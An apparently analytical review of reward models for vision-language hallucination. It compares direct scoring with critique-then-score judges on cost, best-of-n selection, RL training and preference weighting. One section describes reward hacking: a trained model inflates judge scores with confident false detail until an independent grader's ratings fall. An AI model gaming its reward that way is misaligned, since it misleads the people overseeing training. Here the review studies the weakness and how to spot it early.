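The small detector in the phase-wise self-reward paper scores phrases without writing any text. To build its training data, Zhang and colleagues had a vision-language model describe images under four conditions, combining a clear or noisy image with an ordinary prompt or one that invites speculation. They split the descriptions into phrases and asked the model whether the clear image supported each one. They then trained the detector, a version of CLIP, to place supported phrases closer to the image than unsupported ones.

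The detector works while the vision-language model is still writing. Zhang and colleagues had found that hallucinations are most common at the start of a phrase, so they intervene there:

1. The model drafts the next phrase from each of its five most probable first tokens.
2. The detector scores the drafts, and the system accepts the best one if its score exceeds a threshold.
3. If it doesn't, the system rewrites the phrase with a penalty on words that the model would also predict from a distorted image. It adjusts the strength of the penalty within fixed limits and falls back on the best draft so far if this fails.

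On AMBER, this halved the share of invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions, from 7.8% to 3.9%. The share of descriptions with any hallucination fell from 36.4% to 20.1%. The descriptions also covered slightly fewer of the objects in the images, down from 51.0% to 48.2%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing between drafts. With only one draft per phrase, at least 8.3% of the objects were hallucinated, more than without the method. The rate fell to about 7% with three drafts and about 4% with five. The detector is apparently good enough to pick a better phrase from several, even though its published detection figures are inconsistent.

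These results measure the descriptions, so they don't show how well the detector would do on VL-RewardBench. It would probably check for a vase more reliably than for "two white cups to its right", because models like CLIP are often poor at spatial relations. It may also miss the same errors as the model it corrects, because LLaVA-1.5 also has a CLIP encoder and the detector's training labels come from a vision-language model's own judgments. Zhang and colleagues give less weight to low-confidence labels, but a wrong label about the vase would still get full weight if the model's confidence was high.

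## Costs, and use of the scores in selection and training

A direct scoring model needs one pass per answer. A critique-then-score model reads the same input but writes a critique before scoring. A 200-token critique adds 200 sequential steps, and critiques of 16 candidate answers require 3,200 generated tokens. The critiques that Ankner and colleagues print are roughly 300 words each, or about 400 tokens.

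Generating a critique mainly adds delay. Suppose the kitchen photograph, the question and answer B take up 1,200 positions in the sequence. A 200-token critique makes the sequence only a sixth longer, but the trunk processes the first 1,200 positions in parallel and generates the critique one token at a time. A 7B model takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the chip reads all of it for every new token. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so each token takes at least 4 milliseconds and the critique at least 0.8 seconds. Batching greatly reduces the average time per critique, because critiques of 16 answers can share each read of the parameters and take little longer than one.

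*Think Twice* (2025), which presents a text-only judge that reasons in two rounds, reports times measured on two H100s. Its accuracy figures are averages over three text benchmarks.

| Model | Seconds per item | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring model, 7B | 0.015 | 72.3 |
| Direct scoring model, 70B | 0.25 | 78.8 |
| Judge with one round of reasoning, 7B | 5.1 | 73.9 |
| Judge with one round of reasoning, 32B | 10.3 | 81.2 |
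| Judge with two rounds of reasoning, 8B | 9.5 | 82.6 |

The 7B judge takes 340 times as long as the 7B direct scoring model. (Another table in the paper lists that direct scoring model's accuracy as 73.9% instead of 72.3%, which would make the two equally accurate.) The 70B direct scoring model is both faster and more accurate than the 7B judge, so a developer with enough computation might do better with a larger direct scoring model than with a small judge. The best judges are more accurate than either direct scoring model, though. These judges reason at length, and a short critique would take less time. The 0.8 seconds calculated above is about 55 times the direct scoring time. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that generative reward models are about two orders of magnitude slower, in training as well as in use.

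Because of this slowdown, *RLBFF* trained only one generative model, on the data that had worked best for its direct scoring models. A developer who has time for twenty runs of one design and only one run of the other will probably tune the first much better.

### Costs during reinforcement learning

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates that in a large run with 512 prompts per batch, eight answers per prompt and 100,000 batches, the reward model scores about 410 million answers. Writing a 200-token critique of every answer would take 82 billion tokens.

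How much writing critiques slows training depends on how long the rest of the training step takes. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) cites a finding from DeepSpeed Chat, a training system, that generating the answers takes up the largest share of a training step. A model that scores answers directly adds little time. If the answers are 500 tokens long and the critic is as large as the model in training, 200-token critiques add about 40% to the number of generated tokens.

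Developers can reduce the delay by scoring some answers while the model trains on others. *RRC* (2026) does this with several copies of the generative reward model running in parallel. The paper reports a total training cost comparable to that of its baseline, and *Think Twice* makes the same argument for its slow judge. However, the extra copies still need chips to run on.

### Averaging several critiques

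Ankner and colleagues sampled up to 16 critiques of each response and averaged the scores. Accuracy on RewardBench improved only in the reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. These gains are small given that generating 16 critiques takes 16 times as much compute as generating one.

Even on reasoning problems, the 8B model gained consistently only when solutions were one or two sentences long. For longer solutions, accuracy fell once the number of critiques passed eight. This is discouraging for detailed image descriptions, but the pattern may not carry over, because a description lists separate claims, while the steps of a long solution depend on one another.

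MM-RLHF-Reward did worse with several critiques than with one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to occasional inaccurate critiques. But occasional errors should affect an average less than a single sample, so this explanation works only if the single critique was unusually good or the inaccurate ones changed the score a lot. Taking the median would limit the effect of those large changes.

More rounds of reasoning don't reliably help. The 14B judge in *Think Twice* was most accurate with two rounds and got worse with three and four, possibly because it began reporting small errors that weren't there when it rechecked the same answer.

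Averaging two different direct scoring models improved accuracy more. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained one model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and another from InternVL3-8B. Each scored 79.9% overall on VL-RewardBench, and their average scored 83.4%, which required one extra pass. The gain may not extend to hallucinations. When they combined the final BaseReward model with a version built on Qwen2-VL-7B, overall accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.4%, but the hallucination score fell from 92.2% to 91.7%, a difference of two pairs.

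### Choosing the best of several answers

Ankner and colleagues tested selection on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the candidate answers, a reward model picked one, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct compared it with an answer from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 16 candidates, the critique models' win rate was higher than the direct scoring models' by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. These results are averages over four sets of candidates, but with only 500 prompts the 70B gain could easily be noise.

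These gains are less than half as large as those in pairwise accuracy, and may be partly due to the choice of judge. The 405B model that picked the winners was also the critique models' teacher, so the critique models could have learned more of its preferences than the direct scoring models did.

The comparison holds the number of candidates fixed, but not the amount of compute. An 8B model uses 6,400 tokens to write 16 critiques of 400 tokens each. If answers are 500 tokens long, the 8B generator could produce almost 13 more answers with the same number of tokens. A direct scoring model that chose from 28 candidates might close the gap.

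How the developer trains the scoring head matters more than the choice between critique-based and direct scoring. When Ankner and colleagues trained the head on the teacher's critiques instead of the model's own, the win rate with 16 candidates fell by 3.31 points at 8B and 1.56 at 70B. Both drops are larger than the critique models' advantage over direct scoring, so critique models trained this way would perform worse than direct scoring.

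Selection also magnifies occasional misses. In the kitchen example, one critique in five praises the vase and puts answer B ahead of A. Suppose eight of 16 candidates mention a vase and the model critiques each of them once. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight gets a favourable critique, and so beats every faithful answer, is

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83

Averaging 16 critiques per answer would almost eliminate this problem if the misses were random, because every answer with a vase would then score well below the faithful ones. But Ankner and colleagues found no difference in win rate when they did this. One explanation is that their model mostly repeats the same mistakes in every critique of an answer, so more samples can't correct them.

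Even a good reward model can't select a correct answer when every candidate is wrong. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight responses to each question, ranked them with different reward models and trained on the resulting pairs. Better reward models brought only marginal improvements, far smaller than those from human-labelled pairs. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight responses were wrong.

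### Reinforcement learning with BaseReward

*BaseReward* contains a direct comparison of reward signals in training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for one epoch with GRPO, on questions about fine visual details, charts and reasoning. The model wrote eight answers to each question. Every question had a known correct answer, so they could compare four rewards:

- **Exact match:** 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.
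- **BaseReward:** the score from the direct scoring model.
- **Exact match with BaseReward:** 1 for a match, and otherwise the sigmoid of the BaseReward score.
- **R1-Reward:** the judge compares every answer with each of the other seven, in both orders, and each answer's reward is the sum of its results.

| Test | Before training | R1-Reward | Exact match | BaseReward | Exact match with BaseReward |
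| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
| MMBench | 77.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| MMStar | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| V* | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-Wild | 82.3 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
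| WildVision | 48.4 | 51.4 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| MathVista | 61.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 64.3 |

BaseReward beat R1-Reward by half a point on hallucination, and the simple exact-match rule beat both. Zhang and colleagues don't name the hallucination test or repeat the runs, so this gap means little. Their claim that BaseReward is better than R1-Reward on every benchmark is slightly wrong, because R1-Reward is ahead by 0.1 on MMBench and 0.3 on MathVista.

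Combining the exact-match rule with BaseReward gave the best hallucination score, and the best or equal best on all the other tests except V*. This is probably because each signal makes up for a weakness in the other. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, the model learns nothing from the rule, but the BaseReward scores still separate the better answers from the worse ones. If some answers are right, the rule guarantees that no wrong answer outscores them. The rule only works for questions with a short, known answer, so it couldn't score open descriptions like kitchen answers A and B. Training with the rule alone made the model worse on the two conversation tests, LLaVA-Wild and WildVision.

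R1-Reward used much more computation than BaseReward. It needs 56 written comparisons to score eight answers, which BaseReward scores in eight passes. At 200 tokens each, the comparisons would total 11,200 tokens per question, almost three times as many as eight 500-token answers. Zhang and colleagues report that a substantial part of training time was spent waiting for these rewards, though they give no timings. A critique-then-score model would need only eight critiques, or 1,600 tokens at the same length.

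The experiment didn't test a critique-then-score model as a training signal, so it doesn't show how well one would work. It also doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because BaseReward learned from far more preference pairs than R1-Reward.

*SHE* (2025) comes closer to a matched comparison, in a system that judges whether products fit a shopper's search. Reinforcement learning without a learned reward model gave an F1 of 77.04. Adding a direct scoring model raised it to 77.31, and adding a generative one instead raised it to 77.66. The 0.35-point difference between the two reward models is roughly one standard error on a test of about 13,000 examples, so it is at most weak evidence that having the reward model write before it scores helps.

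### Weighting preference pairs

In *MM-RLHF*, the scores from MM-RLHF-Reward set the weight of each preference pair when Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a vision-language model by direct preference optimisation. The loss for one pair is −log σ(β · m), where m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the winning response. The weight β depends on the margin δ between the two scores. With their default settings,

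β = 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5δ)))

and they keep β between 0.1 and 0.15. For the kitchen pair, a critique that catches the vase gives a margin of 2.2 and a weight of 0.133. A critique that praises the vase gives a margin of −0.4, and the weight stays at the minimum of 0.1. This is a forgiving use of a reward model, because the human label still decides which response wins and a bad critique costs the pair only its extra weight.

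The table gives the hallucination results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. POPE asks whether particular objects are in an image. Object HalBench counts invented objects in descriptions.

| Measure | Before | After | Better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE, adversarial questions | 87.08 | 87.68 | Higher |
| POPE, popular objects | 88.32 | 89.02 | Higher |
| POPE, random objects | 89.60 | 90.62 | Higher |
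| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) | 38.54 | 38.54 | Lower |
| MMHal-Bench, average score | 3.22 | 4.08 | Higher |
| Object HalBench, invented share of objects (%) | 8.52 | 7.69 | Lower |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object (%) | 44.00 | 41.67 | Lower |

The improvements in hallucination are small. The MMHal hallucination rate corresponds to 37 of 96 questions both before and after training. The average MMHal score still rose, probably because it also rewards informative answers. The Object HalBench figures are consistent with a set of 300 descriptions, of which 132 contained an invented object before training and 125 after, a drop well within sampling error. By contrast, the model's win rate on WildVision, a test of conversation, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%.

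None of this can be credited to the critiques. The "before" model had no training on the new preference pairs, so the comparison combines the effect of the human labels with that of the weighting. Zhang and colleagues compare weighted with unweighted training elsewhere, and the weighted version does better on average. To isolate the effect of the critique, they would also need a run with weights from a direct scoring model trained on the same pairs. The one alternative they tried, a margin computed from the probabilities of the model being trained, didn't work.

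### What people can do with a critique

A reader can quickly check a critique such as "there is no vase on the table" against the photograph. The developers of the search system in *SHE*, by contrast, couldn't identify the reasons behind their direct scoring model's scores, which made its mistakes hard to diagnose.

A critique can also guide the generating model's revision, for example to remove the vase, but whether it helps depends on what the critic has learned to criticize. Ankner and colleagues prompt the teacher to point out any important information missing from the answer, and the critiques they print are mostly requests for more detail. For kitchen answer A, a request for more detail about the table would encourage the model to add a vase.

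Reward models can also help with relabelling. A direct scoring model can flag pairs where its ranking contradicts the label, but a critique also points to the disputed detail. This could save a lot of time, since annotators for *MM-RLHF* spent more than eight minutes on a typical question with long answers. Zhang and colleagues propose this kind of collaboration between annotators and their reward model as future work.

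Neither Ankner and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when they have a critique. People can easily see whether a table in a photograph has a vase on it, so they should find it easy to dismiss an error that the critique invented. The greater danger is probably a critique that calls an inaccurate answer accurate, because a busy reader may then not check the photograph.

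A critique can mislead even when the score is right, as one of Ankner and colleagues' randomly picked examples shows. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, and the losing response gives −1. The 8B model correctly scores the losing response slightly lower than the winning one, but its critique calls −1 "the only valid solution" and complains mainly about a lack of explanation.

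### How a trained model can exploit the scorer

If a direct scoring model has learned that detailed answers tend to win, the model in training can get higher scores by adding detail, whether or not it is true. A critique-then-score model can also be exploited. If an answer confidently but falsely states that a vase is "clearly visible behind the laptop", the critic may repeat the claim, and the scoring head then receives a favourable critique. Judges that compare two answers are vulnerable to both problems.

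*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this for text by training models against small judges built on Qwen3-1.7B, some of which reasoned before their verdict. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the trained models. All of them eventually earned very high scores from the judge they trained against, but gpt-oss-120b's grades for those trained against judges without reasoning became very low. Its grades for those trained against reasoning judges peaked higher and fell less, but still fell as training went on.

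Written reasoning made the scorer harder to exploit, but it could still be exploited. How far this applies to images is uncertain, because these judges had no scoring head and did not assess images. The remaining vulnerability is also a reason for caution about the reinforcement learning results in *BaseReward*, where training lasted only one epoch and might have ended before any decline began.

Critiques let developers notice exploitation early. If critiques late in a run keep praising "vivid detail" that the photographs don't contain, a developer who samples a few dozen will notice. With a direct scoring model, the developer sees only rising scores and has to compare the answers with the photographs to find the problem.

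### When each design is the better choice

| Situation | Better choice | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning with many answers to score | Direct scoring model | BaseReward beat R1-Reward on seven of nine measures, with eight passes per question instead of 56 comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Catching hallucinations, when the only available critiques are imitations of GPT-4o's | Direct scoring model | 78.4% against 66.1% on the same training pairs, though the scoring heads may have differed (Zhang and colleagues) |
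| Questions with short, known answers | Exact match combined with a direct scoring model | Best hallucination score after training, at 47.5 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Choosing among a few text answers, when delay is acceptable | Critique-then-score model with its head trained on its own critiques | Win rate higher by 1.84 and 0.89 points with 16 candidates (Ankner and colleagues) |
| Few preference pairs, in text | Critique-then-score model | Critique-out-Loud gained 4.4 points with 10% of the data and 1.2 with all of it (Yu and colleagues) |
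| Judging code in multimodal tasks | Generative judge trained by reinforcement learning | 79.6% against 49.3% for direct scoring (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Long training runs against a small text judge | Generative judge that reasons first | Less severe exploitation, though quality still declined (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*) |
| People need to diagnose the scorer's mistakes | Critique-then-score model or a judge that reasons first | Developers couldn't find the reasons behind direct scores (*SHE*) |
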